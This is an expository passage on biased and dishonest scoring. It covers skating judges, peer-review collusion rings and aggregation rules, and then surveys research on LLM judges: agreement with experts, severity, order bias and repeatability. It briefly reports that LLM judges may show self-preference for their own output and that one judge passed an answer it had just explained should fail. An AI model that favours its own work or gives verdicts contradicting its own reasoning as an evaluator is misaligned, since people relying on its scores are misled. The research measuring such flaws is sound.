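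Whether cheating pays depends on four quantities. Let *G* be what the judge gains if the favourite wins, *s* the increase in the chance of winning that the dishonest score brings, *L* the judge's loss if caught, and *c* the chance of getting caught. For a judge who cares only about the expected payoff, cheating pays when

$$sG > cL.$$

If *G* is £2,000, *s* is 0.3 and *L* is £20,000, cheating pays whenever *c* is below 3%. Subjective criteria keep *c* low. Video recordings could expose a timekeeper who adds a second to a runner's time, but a judge who gives an original essay a 4 for originality can say that it seemed derivative.

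A judge's favouritism is easier to detect across many scores than in one. Suppose honest scores have a noise variance of 2, as in the table of three judges. A typical deviation is then about 1.4 points, so nobody would notice one extra point for a friend. But if a judge scores *k* friends, the average of the honest deviations has a standard error of 1.4/√*k*. After eight friends, this is 0.5, and a consistent bias of one point is two standard errors from zero. An organiser who tests 500 honest judges this way will still flag about 11 of them by chance, and the test can't distinguish dishonest bias from unintended bias.

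### The 2002 Olympic pairs event

At the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, five of the nine judges placed Elena Berezhnaya and Anton Sikharulidze of Russia first in the pairs free skate, and four preferred Jamie Sale and David Pelletier of Canada. The judges gave marks out of 6.0, but the result depended only on how the majority ranked the skaters. If one of the five had ranked the Canadians first instead, they would have won the gold medal.

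Marie-Reine Le Gougne, the French judge, had ranked the Russians first. She reportedly told officials that she had been pressured to do so in return for support for the French ice dancers, and later withdrew the claim. AP reported that allegations of vote-swapping and vote-selling led to an investigation by the International Skating Union (ISU) and the International Olympic Committee. The ISU found Le Gougne guilty of misconduct and suspended her. Sale and Pelletier also received gold medals, and the Russians kept theirs.

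Le Gougne's ranking alone could not have exposed a deal, because four other judges had ranked the pairs the same way, so the case depended on what people said afterwards. Even proof of a deal would not have shown that the wrong pair won, since a judge can take a bribe to vote for the better skaters.

### National favouritism

In *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lobbying Implications for Organizational Decision Making* (2006), the economist Eric Zitzewitz found that judges in both figure skating and ski jumping favoured athletes from their own country. He compared the marks judges gave compatriots with the marks other judges gave the same performances, so differences in the athletes' ability cancelled out.

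This finding alone could reflect unintended bias, or a taste for the style of skating taught in the judge's country. But the favouritism varied with the stakes, how closely people were watching, and how subjective the marked aspect of the performance was. Taste should not depend much on who is watching, so at least some judges were probably calculating.

Zitzewitz found that other ski jumping judges partly compensated for a colleague's favouritism by marking that colleague's compatriot down. In figure skating, he found signs that blocs of judges supported each other's athletes. He also found that biased judges were less likely to get an Olympic appointment in ski jumping but more likely to get one in skating. A central body chose the ski jumping judges, while skating judges were chosen by national federations, which have a reason to send loyal judges if they want medals.

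### Averages, trimmed averages and medians

Organisers who can't identify a dishonest judge can still limit each judge's influence on the result. If the result is a plain average of nine marks, a judge who changes their mark by *d* changes the result by *d*/9. Only the scale limits *d*, so on a scale of 0 to 100 one dishonest judge can distort the result by up to about 11 points.

Many panels therefore drop the highest and lowest marks and average the other seven. Suppose a judge's honest mark is *h*, the highest mark from anyone else is *M*, and the judge jumps above *M*. The inflated mark is now the highest, so it drops out. But the organisers would otherwise have dropped *M*, and now they count it. If *h* would have counted, *M* takes its place among the seven, and the result rises by

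$$\frac{M-h}{7}.$$

If *h* was the lowest mark, the organisers would have dropped it anyway, and the rise is no larger than this. The judge cannot raise the result further, whatever mark they give.

The median of nine marks is the fifth when they are put in order. As long as dishonest judges are a minority, it stays within the range of the honest marks. If four of the nine judges are dishonest, at least one of the five highest marks is honest, so the median can't be above every honest mark. At least one of the five lowest is also honest, so the median can't be below every honest mark either.

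Take the nine scores for the dissenting essay from before: 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9.

| | Average of nine | Average without top and bottom | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest scores | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7 |
| One judge moves from 7 to 8 | 7.11 | 7.14 | 7 |
| One judge moves from 7 to 10 | 7.33 | 7.29 | 7 |
| Two judges move from 7 to 10 | 7.67 | 7.71 | 8 |
| Three judges move from 7 to 10 | 8.00 | 8.14 | 8 |

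Trimming hardly helps here. It reduces the damage from a lone 10 from 0.33 points to 0.29, because a 10 isn't far above the highest honest score. It would help far more if the judge could give a 100. A judge who inflates a score by only one point has more influence with trimming than without it, because the score isn't dropped and counts for a seventh of the result instead of a ninth.

Two colluding judges weaken trimming further. When both give a 10, the organisers drop one 10 and count the other, along with the honest 9 they would otherwise have dropped. The sum of the seven counted scores rises by 9 + 10 − 7 − 7 = 5, which raises the result by 0.71. Dropping two scores from each end would remove both 10s, but it would also discard four of the nine scores. The median can move too, here by a whole point. Its guarantee is weak when honest scores are far apart. If five honest judges give 5,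 6, 7, 8 and 9 and four dishonest ones give 10, the median is 9, the highest honest score.

All these rules treat an honest dissenter like a cheat. Suppose eight judges give the dissenting essay a 7, and the ninth, who is the only one to check the parish registers, gives it a 10. The trimmed average and the median are both 7, so the ninth judge's higher score has no effect. The plain average is 7.33, which at least moves toward the informed judge's score. The median also wastes information when everyone is honest. With nine judges and bell-shaped noise, its variance is about 50% larger than that of the average.

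Organisers can recover some of this loss by asking a judge to explain an extreme score before discarding it, at least when the judge can point to something as easy to check as the registers.

Zitzewitz concluded that both sports, especially figure skating, discarded extreme marks too aggressively, and that this may have contributed to vote trading in figure skating. Discarding extreme marks may encourage vote trading because it leaves a lone judge with very little influence, so a judge who wants to help a compatriot has to recruit another judge.

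### The 2026 Olympic ice dance final

Two years after Salt Lake City, the ISU replaced the 6.0 system with one that adds up points. In ice dance, a technical panel identifies each element, such as a lift or a step sequence, and the element's difficulty determines its base value. Nine judges then grade how well the couple performed it, from −5 to +5, and mark three broader qualities (composition, presentation and skating skills) out of 10. For each grade and mark, the ISU drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the other seven. The couple with the highest total over the rhythm dance and the free dance wins the title.

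At the Milan Cortina Olympics in February 2026, Laurence Fournier Beaudry and Guillaume Cizeron of France beat Madison Chock and Evan Bates of the United States by 1.43 points in ice dance, according to Michigan Public's *USA's Madison Chock and Evan Bates win ice dance silver* (2026). AP reports that the French judge, Jezabel Dabouis, favoured the French couple by nearly eight points in the free dance.

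The ISU's *Judges Details per Skater* (2026) lists every mark for the free dance, and an ISU sheet with the same title covers the rhythm dance. Both sheets identify the judges only by number. But Los Andes' *Estalla la polémica en los Juegos Olímpicos de Invierno* (2026), an Argentine newspaper report, gives the French judge's totals for both couples, which match those of judge 1 in the free dance and judge 5 in the rhythm dance.

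To get each judge's total, we multiply the grades by the value of one grade step for that element, which we can work out from the sheet, and add the base values and the weighted marks for the three qualities. Subtracting the American total from the French one gives these gaps for the free dance:

| Judge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French lead | +7.71 | −0.71 | +4.29 | −0.02 | −4.11 | +1.01 | −1.35 | −3.67 | +3.25 |

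Five judges preferred the Americans, as the Olympic reference site Olympedia also reports, though one did so by only 0.02 points. The Americans would have won the free dance under a majority rule like the one in 2002, but they lost it by 0.97 points under the points rule.

We can also recompute the result with the French judge left out. The organisers would then drop the highest and lowest of eight marks and average the other six. The next table shows who leads under each method. The recomputed figures may be off by a hundredth or two because of rounding.

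| Method | Free dance | Rhythm dance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official result | French by 0.97 | French by 0.46 | French by 1.43 |
| French judge left out of the free dance only | Americans by 0.09 | French by 0.46 | French by 0.37 |
| French judge left out of both dances | Americans by 0.09 | Americans by 0.44 | Americans by 0.53 |
| Average of all nine totals | French by 0.71 | French by 0.26 | French by 0.97 |
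| Median of all nine totals | Americans by 0.84 | Americans by 0.24 | Americans by 1.08 |

AP says that the Americans would have won gold without the French judge's score. That is true only if we remove her marks from both dances. If we remove only her free dance marks, the French couple still wins.

More than half of the 1.43-point margin came from one decision by the technical panel rather than from the judges. The panel gave the French couple level 4 for their pattern step sequence and the Americans level 3, which made the French couple's total base value in the rhythm dance 0.75 points higher. The two couples had the same total base value in the free dance.

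### The ISU's defence

CNA's *Figure skating-ISU stands by ice dance scoring amid Olympic fan backlash* reports that the ISU expressed "full confidence in the scores given" and said it is normal for scores to vary across a panel. The ISU also pointed to its safeguards: the scoring system usually drops the highest and lowest marks for each element and averages the rest, a technical panel reviews the elements, an Officials' Assessment Committee provides further oversight, and judges are trained regularly.

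A range of scores is normal. Two other judges favoured the French couple by more than three points, and two favoured the Americans by a similar amount. The French judge gave her compatriots a total of 137.45, about one point less than Judge 9 did.

Trimming did very little to limit the French judge's influence, because it removes extreme marks and hers were mostly ordinary. She gave 24 grades and marks to the two couples in the free dance. Every time she marked the French couple, at least one other judge gave them the same mark or a higher one. Only one of her marks for the Americans was lower than every other judge's, a 9.5 for presentation when the next lowest was 9.75. Her gap of nearly eight points came from repeatedly choosing the more favourable of two or three common marks for the French and the less favourable for the Americans. Trimming increased the French lead in the free dance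 from 0.71 to 0.97 points, partly because it removed a 0 that judge 4 had given the French couple's twizzles, a series of fast travelling turns.

Dropping a judge's entire contribution when the total gap is extreme would catch this pattern, but it would also make it easy to silence a judge who noticed the same fault in several elements.

An outlying score does not prove misconduct. Suppose honest judges' gaps follow a bell curve with the spread found among the other eight judges. A given honest judge would then be this far above the others about one time in fifty, but about one panel in five would include at least one such judge, so a gap this large somewhere on a panel is not unusual. The one-in-fifty figure is fairer here because people had reason to look at the French judge before seeing any marks. She also favoured the French couple by 5.7 points in the rhythm dance, more than any other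 judge did. AP reports that at the Grand Prix Final in December, she placed them only narrowly behind the Americans in the free dance despite two deductions and a bad fall.

Together these results suggest a consistent preference for the French couple, but they don't show its cause. She may sincerely admire the way they skate, she may have an unintended bias towards compatriots, or she may have wanted them to win. Since the score sheet would look the same in all three cases, investigators would need other evidence, such as messages, payments or a witness, to establish dishonesty. The marks justify an inquiry, and Los Andes and AP report that the American couple had little recourse without one.

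### Hiding or publishing the judges' names

After 2002, the ISU tried to prevent deals by hiding which judge had given which mark. The reasoning resembles the case for a secret ballot. Someone who buys a vote wants to check that the seller delivered, and judges who trade votes want to check on each other. If nobody can match marks to names, they have to trust someone who has agreed to cheat. Anonymity may also protect an honest judge from a federation that expected more loyalty.

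The drawback is that journalists, statisticians and honest colleagues can't check either. Zitzewitz studied the change in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (2014). He could no longer compare individual judges' marks, but he still knew which countries had judges on each panel, so he measured whether skaters got better scores when a compatriot was on the panel. This measure suits the question because it combines direct favouritism with any votes the compatriot obtained by trading.

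The advantage of having a compatriot on the panel increased slightly after the reforms. Anonymity may have reduced vote trading but freed judges to favour their own skaters, with the second effect slightly larger. The comparison can't isolate the effect of anonymity, because the ISU introduced a new scoring system and other changes in the same period. Still, it provides no evidence that hiding judges' names made judging fairer overall. In 2016, ISU members voted to end anonymous judging, which is why outsiders could identify the French judge's marks in Milan.

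Whether judges' names help monitors or conspirators depends only on who sees them. Organisers could give a separate investigator every judge's marks without publishing them, which would allow monitoring without helping anyone who buys a vote. This works only if the investigator is willing to act. The ISU has created an integrity unit that can investigate and prosecute corruption and competition manipulation but cannot decide cases.

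The ISU has also begun to rank judges with a new system that assesses their accuracy, consistency and fairness, using three seasons of data from 84 competitions and more than 500 judges, according to the skating news site Golden Skate. It plans to use the rankings when it appoints judges for the World Championships, starting next season. That could weaken the career incentive Zitzewitz described for judges to be loyal to their federations.

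If the system defines accuracy as closeness to the panel's average, a judge who wants another appointment has an incentive to guess what the others will say. A judge who believes a performance deserves a 9 but expects the panel to average 7 can improve their ranking by reporting a 7, which leaves the panel with one fewer independent opinion. The scores would agree more closely, and a bloc that marked together would look accurate. Comparing a judge's marks for compatriots with the same judge's marks for everyone else would test for favouritism more directly, because a judge with unusual tastes would differ from the panel in both groups.

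Lenta.ru's *ISU рассмотрит возможность разрешить фигуристам оспаривать оценки судей* (2026), a Russian news report from October, cites the head of the technical committee for single and pair skating as saying that the ISU will discuss letting skaters contest judges' marks. An appeal would be fairly simple for a wrongly identified element, but for a presentation mark the appeal panel would have to replace one opinion with another.

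### Competitors who review one another

Unlike skating judges, scientists who review papers for a conference often compete with the people they judge, because they have papers of their own under review. The number of places is limited, so a harsh review of someone else's work can help the reviewer.

Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing tested the effect of this conflict in *Peer Review and Competition in the Art Exhibition Game* (2016). Participants in a laboratory created images on a computer, submitted them to exhibitions and scored each other's submissions. Images with good enough reviews went on display and earned money for their creators. In one condition, each displayed image earned a fixed reward. In the other, creators whose images were in the same exhibition shared the reward, so each additional image accepted reduced what the others earned.

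Competition led to more unfair reviews and less agreement between reviewers. It also made the images more varied and innovative. Reviewers rejected more work when they had to compete, but the average quality of the displayed images was no better, because they rejected more of the good images as well. The researchers measured quality using 23,627 ratings from people online who had nothing to gain.

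The game used small payments and images made in minutes, so we can't use it to estimate how common such behaviour is among scientists, who have reputations to protect. But the researchers changed the incentive themselves and compared the reviews, so they did not have to infer a motive from scores, as with the skating data. The online ratings also provided an outside standard, though these raters could disagree with the participants about what makes a good image.

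The history society could get plenty of expertise cheaply by asking entrants to score each other's essays. But if three entrants scored each essay, one of them could lower a rival's average by a full point by taking three points off. Each entrant could do this to several rivals, and a conflict-of-interest rule couldn't exclude them because every entrant would have the same conflict.

### Collusion in conference peer review

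Reviewers can also collude, as the computer scientist Michael Littman described in *Collusion Rings Threaten the Integrity of Computer Science Research* (2021). Members of a ring submit papers and tell each other the titles, which defeats the rule that reviewers shouldn't know whose work they are reading. Large conferences let reviewers bid for the papers they would like to review. The members hide their connections, bid for each other's papers and write glowing reviews of any they are assigned.

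Collusion is effective when the panel is small. Suppose a paper needs an average score of 6 to be accepted, and three honest reviewers would each give it a 5. Replacing one of them with a colluder who gives it an 8 raises the average to 6. Dropping the highest and lowest scores would leave only the middle one, which would stop one colluder but not two. Editors would also find it hard to act on the 8 alone. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, honest reviewers disagreed so much that an isolated high score was not unusual.

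Organisers can intervene earlier by making it harder for colluders to get the papers they want. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that assigns papers partly at random and caps the probability that any reviewer receives any particular paper. On data from past conferences, the method could limit a manipulator's chance of getting a desired paper to 50% while keeping the quality of the match between reviewers and papers above 90% of the best possible. If the two assignments in a trade were independent, both colluders would then get the papers they wanted at most a quarter of the time.

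The cap also works against reviewers who seek out a paper to get it rejected. Unlike trimming, it doesn't discard the opinion of an honest dissenter. But it will sometimes keep the best-qualified reviewer from getting the paper, which does the most harm in small fields where only a few people can spot an error.

### Scores that protect the evaluator

Some evaluators don't care who wins but strongly want to avoid blame. A bail judge who releases someone dangerous may face a public outcry, while one who detains a harmless person rarely does. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before competitive partisan elections, which increase the risk of blame, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly after the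 vote.

The judges had probably not learned to trust the algorithm, since the change faded so quickly. They may have wanted to look tough, or to be able to say that they had followed its advice. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed when they followed the algorithm more often, even though earlier work by the same researchers found that most bail judges made worse decisions when they overrode it. The additional detention seems to have done little for the public, although it may have been useful to the judges.

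This complicates the case for publicity as a remedy. Zitzewitz's skating and ski jumping judges adjusted their favouritism according to how closely people were watching. The bail judges also responded to an audience, but by making the decision easiest to defend. An essay judge who has to justify every score in public might stop favouring a friend, but might also stop giving a 9 to an essay that rejects the question, because a 2 is easier to defend from the sheet.

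### Honest evaluators with false information

People who can't influence the judges may try to deceive them instead. An entrant could invent a source, hide a weakness or present someone else's work as their own. The judges then score in good faith, but they are mistaken about what they are scoring.

Rules for combining judges' scores don't help much against forged evidence, because all the judges see the same forgery. If nine judges believe a forged parish register and each give an essay a 9, the average, the trimmed average and the median are all 9, and nobody's score stands out. A judge who suspected the forgery and gave the essay a 3 would probably be right, but trimming would remove that score.

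## How automated scorers work and how far they agree with people

People decide what an automated scorer measures, which marks it learns from or what instructions it gets. Their judgement therefore affects every score, even when the scorer is a program that counts footnotes and can't be biased by friendships or career interests.

### A formula over measured features

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, describe early essay scorers that combined measures of features such as essay length, sentence complexity and variety of vocabulary into a single score. In the simplest version, people set the weight of each measure by hand.

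Suppose the history society scores essays by dividing the number of words by 1,000, dividing the number of footnotes by 10 and adding the results. The dissenting essay has 4,800 words and 20 footnotes, so it gets 4.8 + 2 = 6.8. Its rival has 5,000 words and 30 footnotes, so it gets 5 + 3 = 8. Scoring an essay this way takes only arithmetic, which anyone can check. Somebody used judgement earlier, in deciding that words and footnotes indicate quality and that ten footnotes are worth as much as a thousand words. The formula doesn't check sources, so a footnote to a forged register adds as much to the score as a footnote to a real one.

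### A model trained on human marks

A trained model gets its weights from past marks. Suppose the society's judges gave 5, 8 and 8 to three earlier essays with 10, 20 and 30 footnotes. The straight line with the smallest total squared error is

$$\text{mark} = 4 + 0.15 \times \text{footnotes},$$

which predicts 5.5, 7 and 8.5 for those essays. A new essay with 16 footnotes gets 4 + 2.4 = 6.4. Real systems use many features and often thousands of essays, and their developers test them on essays left out of the training. Neural networks don't need hand-picked features, because they turn the text itself into numbers and adjust how they do so during training.

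An automated scorer trained on human marks gets its judgement mainly from the people who gave those marks. If they gave low marks to entries that rejected the question, a model that can detect such entries will give them low marks too. Goldberg's formulas reproduced clinical psychologists' judgements in much the same way.

Trained models can still beat newer designs on narrow tasks. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used 1,240 university students' answers to four chemistry questions, which human graders had marked against 27 yes-or-no criteria. An earlier team had trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on most of these marks, and it matched the graders on 86.8% of decisions in the remaining answers. Gemini 3 Flash, run as an LLM judge in early 2026 for *Autorubric*, matched them on 78.0% of decisions without examples and 80.7% with five marked examples. RoBERTa had the advantage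 of roughly 250 marked answers to each question, which a prize that sets a new question every year would not have.

### An LLM judge with a list of items

An LLM judge needs only a rubric and a prompt, with no marks to train on. In Rao and Callison-Burch's design, a program sends the work to the judge once for each rubric item. The judge returns a verdict and a short explanation each time, and the program adds up the points.

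*ResearchRubrics*, by Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), provides a typical scoring rule. It is a set of 101 research questions with rubrics written by experts, for testing AI systems that produce long research reports. Each item has a weight *w* between −5 and 5, with negative weights for faults. The judge's verdict *m* is 1 if the item is satisfied, 0.5 if it is partly satisfied and 0 if it is not. The score is

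$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i}.$$

The denominator includes only the positive weights, so a report that satisfies every good item and has none of the faults scores 1. Here is how the rule might work for the essay prize:

| Item | Weight | Dissenting essay | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why the population fell | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses primary sources | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Says something new | 3 | 1 | 0 |
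| Is clearly written | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Contains a serious factual error | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | 9/14 = 0.64 | 9/14 = 0.64 |

The essays tie, but if the judge detects that the population never fell, the rival loses four points and drops to 5/14, or 0.36. Whether it detects this may depend on whether the prompt includes the parish registers.

Small settings can also change a score. Rao and Callison-Burch let the judge reply that it cannot assess an item, and the organiser chooses how to score that reply. Suppose the judge gives it when asked whether the dissenting essay explains the fall. If the program counts the item as zero, the essay still scores 0.64. If the program skips the item, it also removes the item's weight from the denominator, and the essay scores a perfect 9/9.

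Scoring each criterion separately can make automated scores less accurate, even though it should reduce the halo effect. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods on four sets of expert-graded work, including student essays and answers to biology questions. Overall, putting the whole rubric in one prompt brought the scores closest to the experts'. Splitting the rubric into criteria consistently did worse, possibly because a judge that sees one criterion at a time can't account for how the criteria interact. In several cases, the single prompt also matched or beat a small pilot group of non-expert graders, at less than a thousandth of the cost.

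### Agreement on yes-or-no items

Sharma and colleagues had nine experts mark 303 reports and compared the experts' verdicts with those of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all leading models in 2025. They measured agreement with macro F1.

Suppose experts mark 70 of 100 items as satisfied. A judge marks 60 as satisfied, and the experts agree on 54 of those. The judge's precision is the share of its "satisfied" verdicts that the experts confirm, 54/60 or 0.90. Its recall is the share of the experts' "satisfied" verdicts that it also gives, 54/70 or 0.77. F1 combines the two:

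$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

This gives an F1 of 0.83 for "satisfied". For "not satisfied", 24 of the judge's 40 verdicts are correct, and they cover 24 of the 30 items the experts marked that way, so F1 is 0.69. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the two, 0.76. A judge that always answered "satisfied" would agree with the experts on 70% of the items, but its macro F1 would be only 0.41 because it would never find a failure.

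On yes-or-no verdicts, the three models reached a macro F1 of 0.72 to 0.76, which Sharma and colleagues report as 12 to 17 points or more below the best human agreement. When they added a "partly satisfied" verdict, the models' scores fell to between 0.53 and 0.57. They attribute the fall to the ambiguity of that verdict, but some of it comes simply from having three verdicts instead of two. If all verdicts are equally common, random guessing gives a macro F1 of 0.50 with two verdicts and 0.33 with three.

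The wording of the items strongly affected agreement. Adding brief examples raised it by up to four points, but having a language model expand the items with extra qualifiers and examples lowered it by about 20 points.

### Agreement on subjective criteria

The raw figures in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) fit the expectation that models match people better on objective criteria than on subjective ones. Machine learning experts, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all compared the same pairs of research plans, which language models had written. The three models agreed with the experts' majority view 78% to 84% of the time on which plan better addressed the requirements, but only 50% to 66% of the time on which was clearer to carry out.

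However, one plan in each pair came from a model that the researchers had trained to satisfy rubrics. The experts preferred that plan on requirements 77% of the time, so a judge could often agree with them just by favouring that model's plans. Correcting for chance removes most of the difference in agreement between requirements and clarity. GPT-5's kappa was 0.33 on both criteria, while Claude Sonnet 4's was −0.09 on requirements and 0.22 on clarity. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the experts more on requirements than on clarity.

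*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. The study used 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages, each scored by three people. The automated judges were DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. "Task quality" meant meeting requirements that a rater could check. The researchers classed the other two criteria as subjective, although people can check at least some hallucinations (invented facts). The table gives average correlations between pairs of scorers.

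| Criterion | Model and person | Two people | Model as share of human level | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% | 0.530 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% | 0.356 |
| Hallucinations | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% | 0.349 |

These figures compare each model with one person at a time. Many studies compare a model with the average of several people, which makes the model look better because averaging removes some of the raters' noise. If a scorer has a correlation of *r* with each of *n* raters, and any two raters have a correlation of *ρ*, its correlation with their average is

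$$r\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}},$$

assuming the raters' scores are equally spread out. For task quality, *r* is 0.418, *ρ* is 0.474 and *n* is 3, which gives 0.519. Mukherjee and colleagues got the same figure from the data. It is higher than the 0.474 between two people, so a careless comparison would suggest that the models had overtaken them.

The results may not apply to English or to newer models. But the same models scored the same answers on all three criteria, so differences in language or model can't explain why agreement was lower on the subjective ones.

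### Severity

Some disagreement comes from differences in strictness. In Goel and colleagues' study, the models agreed with only 22% to 49% of the experts' judgements that a rubric item was satisfied, but with 89% to 98% of their judgements that one was not. The experts tended to accept any item that a plan addressed, even imperfectly. The models' grading scheme required them to fail an item if the relevant part of the plan had any of seven general faults, such as vagueness or unnecessary cost. The experts and models were therefore partly applying different standards, and the figures don't show which was closer to the intended one.

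LLM judges can also be too lenient. Rao and Callison-Burch report that Gemini 3 Flash scored a set of artificial chatbot conversations an average of 0.17 above the reference scores on a scale from 0 to 1, although those reference scores also came from a language model.

Kucia and colleagues found the opposite with essays. They tested three sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of GPT-OSS, which anyone can download and none of which were recent by late 2026. On average, every model gave lower marks than people, and the models were particularly harsh on grammar. The closest agreement with people was a weighted kappa of 0.60, for a single overall mark on American school essays, which is below the 0.70 that testing programmes commonly require. On essays by English learners, where the models had to score six qualities, none exceeded 0.32.

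If a model ranks essays perfectly but scores each one a point too low, its weighted kappa falls. An organiser can correct for this, as for a harsh human judge, by using a small set of human marks to estimate the offset.

### Why agreement among models is not accuracy

Models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes, so agreement among several LLM judges may not be a sign of quality, although people who distrust a single judge often treat it as one. In Mukherjee and colleagues' data, two models agreed about linguistic acceptability as closely as two people did, while a model and a person agreed much less.

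We can use the formula above to estimate how much a larger panel would help. This time, *ρ* is the correlation between two members of the panel, and *r* is the correlation between one member and a person outside it. The next table shows the panel average's expected correlation with that person.

| Panel | Task quality | Linguistic acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 model | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 5 models | 0.53 | 0.30 |
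| Unlimited similar models | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| 1 person | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| 5 people | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Unlimited similar people | 0.69 | 0.60 |

For linguistic acceptability, an unlimited number of similar models would predict a person's score about as well as one other person does. For task quality, five models would do better than one person but worse than five people.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether clearer rubrics would help. Their panel of judges, from October 2026, was Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The judges first scored a small sample clause by clause. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote 23 of the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, using the judges' reasons and, where possible, examples. As a control, it also rewrote 23 clauses that the researchers drew at random from the rest. Human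 marks were not used to choose or edit the clauses.

The researchers measured agreement among the judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for more than two scorers. On a set of news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised alpha from 0.577 to 0.646, while rewriting randomly chosen ones had almost no effect. The editor had therefore found and removed real differences in interpretation.

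The judges got no closer to the experts who had rated the same summaries. Han and Kim measured agreement with the experts using Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau changed by −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021, so a large improvement is unlikely but a small one is possible. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, the procedure produced no clear gain in either kind of agreement. Three of the five judges and the editor were Claude models, which may have made it easier for the judges to reach the same interpretation.

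The procedure doesn't show which reading of a clause the experts intended. If five models disagreed about whether the dissenting essay answers the question, an editor might settle on the reading that gives it a low score. The models would then agree, which would hide the problem their disagreement had revealed. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find the ambiguous clauses, then using a small set of human marks or the original instructions to raters to decide what those clauses should mean.

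Models can also agree on a plain mistake. On one item for the medical conversations, an answer passes only if it asks no follow-up questions. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed an answer that contained only follow-up questions. Haiku correctly explained that such an answer should fail, but passed it anyway.

### Order, length and a model's own work

Many LLM judges compare two answers instead of scoring each one, and the order of the answers can affect the result. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) presented the same pairs to 21 models in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Reasoning models and the strongest general models were generally less biased. But the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro had a bias of 3.8 points, and GPT-5.4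 and DeepSeek V3.2 had biases of 5 points or more.

An average position bias near zero can hide contradictions that cancel out. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) counted how often a judge chose the same position after the two texts were swapped, and so preferred a different text each time. GPT-5.2 did this for 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset, and the much older GPT-4o-mini did it for 78.7% in another. Random choice would give 50%. Kimi-K2.6 contradicted itself less often.

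The direction of the bias also varies. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used news summaries, it mostly favoured the second. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second summary even more strongly. Of the 908 comparisons that the order affected, it chose the second-placed summary in both orders 794 times and the first-placed summary in both orders once.

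*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that such figures are a poor measure of a judge, because contradictions depend heavily on how close the two answers are. Mistakes about nearly equal answers do little harm to a ranking of many AI systems. They matter more for a prize, where the final choice may well be between two close entries. The society could run every comparison in both orders and treat a contradiction as a tie.

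Scoring essays one at a time still leaves an order effect, because the prompt has to list the possible scores in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests a remedy that rotates the list so that each score appears equally often in each position.

Length is harder to assess because longer work may contain more information. Sharma and colleagues tested three research systems. For two of them, the correlation between a report's length and its score was 0.24 to 0.28, so length accounted for at most about 8% of the variation in scores. The researchers think this correlation mainly reflects the extra information in longer reports, but they say that settling the question would take an experiment that varies length while keeping the information constant.

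Dev and colleagues list self-preference, where a model favours its own output, among the known flaws of LLM judges. In Goel and colleagues' comparison of research plans, GPT-5 came top and was also one of the three judges. It still came top when they used only the other two judges, so self-preference may have enlarged its lead but didn't create it. A more direct test would use Zitzewitz's method for skating judges and compare a model's marks for its own work with other judges' marks for the same work.

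### Repeatability

Han and Kim scored part of their material three times with each judge. On the news summaries, rated on a five-point scale, two runs differed on 2% of ratings with Claude Haiku 4.5, 6% with Claude Sonnet 5.5, 9% with Claude Opus 5.5, 10% with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 25% with GPT-6 Luna. The rates were lower for yes-or-no verdicts about medical conversations, ranging from zero with Haiku to 9% with Luna.

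Haiku was the most repeatable judge here, at a setting that minimises random variation, but it had the strongest order bias in *BayesJudge*. Repeating a comparison in the same order would mostly have reproduced that bias.

Rewording the prompt can change scores even when repeated runs agree. With the best essay scorer in Kucia and colleagues' study, replacing a short prompt with the full rubric raised weighted kappa from 0.53 to 0.60 for a single overall mark, but lowered it from 0.32 to 0.24 for six separate qualities. Han and Kim found that the official prompt for grading the medical conversations gave a macro F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.68 for a plain version of the rubric. Whether a longer prompt helps may therefore depend on the task. Language models are also sensitive to the wording of questions about insurance disputes.

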